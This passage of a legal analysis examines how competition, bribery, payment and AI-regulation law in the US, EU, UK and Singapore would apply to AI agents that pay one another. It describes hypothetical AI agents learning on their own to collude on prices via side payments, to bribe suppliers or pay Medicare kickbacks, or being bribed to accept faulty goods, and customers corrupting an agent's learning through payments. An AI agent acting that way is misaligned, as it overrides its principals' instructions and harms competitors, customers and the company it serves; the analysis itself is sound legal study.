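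The law is hardest to apply when two agents learn to pay each other without instructions. Under American law, similar prices alone don't prove an agreement, which makes collusion between pricing algorithms hard to prosecute. Collusion through side payments should be easier to prosecute. When one agent offers money on condition that the other bids low, and the other does so and keeps the money, that looks much more like an agreement than two prices rising together. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission says that a company can't avoid liability by blaming a pricing algorithm, because the algorithm remains under the company's control. The same reasoning would seem to cover an agent that pays.

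American prosecutors generally have to prove intent in a criminal case, which would be difficult if no employee knew about the payments. Private victims don't have to prove intent in most civil cases and can claim three times their losses. In the EU, fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In January 2026, California added a rule against using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, which could apply when competitors use agents from the same supplier.

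### Bribes and kickbacks

Bribery law fits agents less well, because legislators wrote it with people in mind. The UK's Bribery Act 2010, which covers private business as well as officials, forbids giving a person an advantage intending that someone will perform a function improperly. A manager who sets up an agent to bribe a supplier's staff commits this offence. If the agent found the tactic by itself, no human had the required intention. A company can also be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by a "person" who performs services for it, but software probably isn't a person for this purpose.

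The case is even stranger when an agent receives the bribe. Suppose a company uses an agent to check deliveries, and a supplier pays that agent to accept faulty goods. The company owns the agent's wallet, so the bribe goes to the company being cheated. A court might more readily treat this as fraud than as bribery.

The United States has no general federal law against bribery between private businesses, though many states have one. New York's covers benefits given to someone else's agent or employee, without the principal's consent, to influence the recipient's conduct. Federal law is stricter in health care, where the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids knowingly and wilfully paying for referrals under public programmes. If a clinic's agent starts paying a scheduling agent $5 for each Medicare patient, the clinic may at first lack the knowledge the statute requires. That defence becomes much weaker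 once the clinic's staff see the payments and let them continue.

### Payment and stablecoin rules

Payment law mostly determines who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The provider must refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer normally bears at most €50 of the loss from a stolen card or password.

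American rules for electronic transfers protect consumers but not businesses. The protection doesn't cover transfers made by someone the consumer has given access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. If courts apply this exception to software, someone who gives an agent their card details won't be able to claim that its overspending was unauthorised. An x402 payment from a wallet that the owner controls directly may not involve a bank, which would leave no one able to refund it.

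These rules don't address whether a payment was a bribe, and neither do the rules for stablecoins. The American GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027, restricts who may issue payment stablecoins and requires issuers to hold full reserves and be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. Since June 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required issuers of tokens tied to a single currency to be authorised and to redeem the tokens at face value. A victim might recover money through a freeze, but only after someone detects the abuse and finds the wallet.

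### Guidance for AI agents

Singapore's guide is the most detailed of the official documents on agents discussed here. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the January 2026 version as a guide to best practice, which means the guide creates no new offences. The May version states that the companies that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do, including actions that no one instructed. It tells companies to specify outside suppliers' duties in their contracts and, where possible, to enforce limits through access controls instead of only telling the agent what not to do. IMDA also warns that pricing agents from different companies might converge on higher prices without being told to collude, but it sets no specific rule for payments between agents.

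In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026. It began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST planned meetings with companies in finance, health care and education to inform future standards and possible guidance. NIST is using the request and the concept paper to gather information, and neither is legally binding. Identity standards could still matter a good deal, because a court can't hold an agent's owner responsible without first identifying the owner.

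Since 2023, the UK government has left AI mainly to existing regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority would therefore deal with collusion between companies' agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with the payment companies it supervises, both under the laws they already enforce.

### Rules about what an agent learns

The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on manipulating an agent's learning, but it addresses the subject only indirectly, in two ways. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban protects people, an agent that manipulates another agent breaks it only if people are manipulated as a result.

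Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to guard against attempts to corrupt their training data, and to reduce harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. These duties fall on the developer of the agent under attack, not the attacker. They cover only certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that sells research summaries would normally not be covered. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

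The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A person injured by a corrupted agent could therefore claim against its manufacturer, but a business that only lost money could not.

IMDA lists the poisoning of an agent's memory among common security threats, and again treats prevention as the job of the company that deploys the agent. Computer misuse laws apply to the attacker, but generally only where there is unauthorised access or interference. They would cover someone who breaks into a system to change its recorded rewards, but generally not a customer who pays more for flattering summaries, because that customer is using the shop as its owner intended.

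The seller can forbid customers in the terms of sale from using payments to change the agent's behaviour, which would make manipulation a breach of contract. To win a claim, the seller would have to prove that the customer was training the agent and hadn't simply preferred the flattering summaries.
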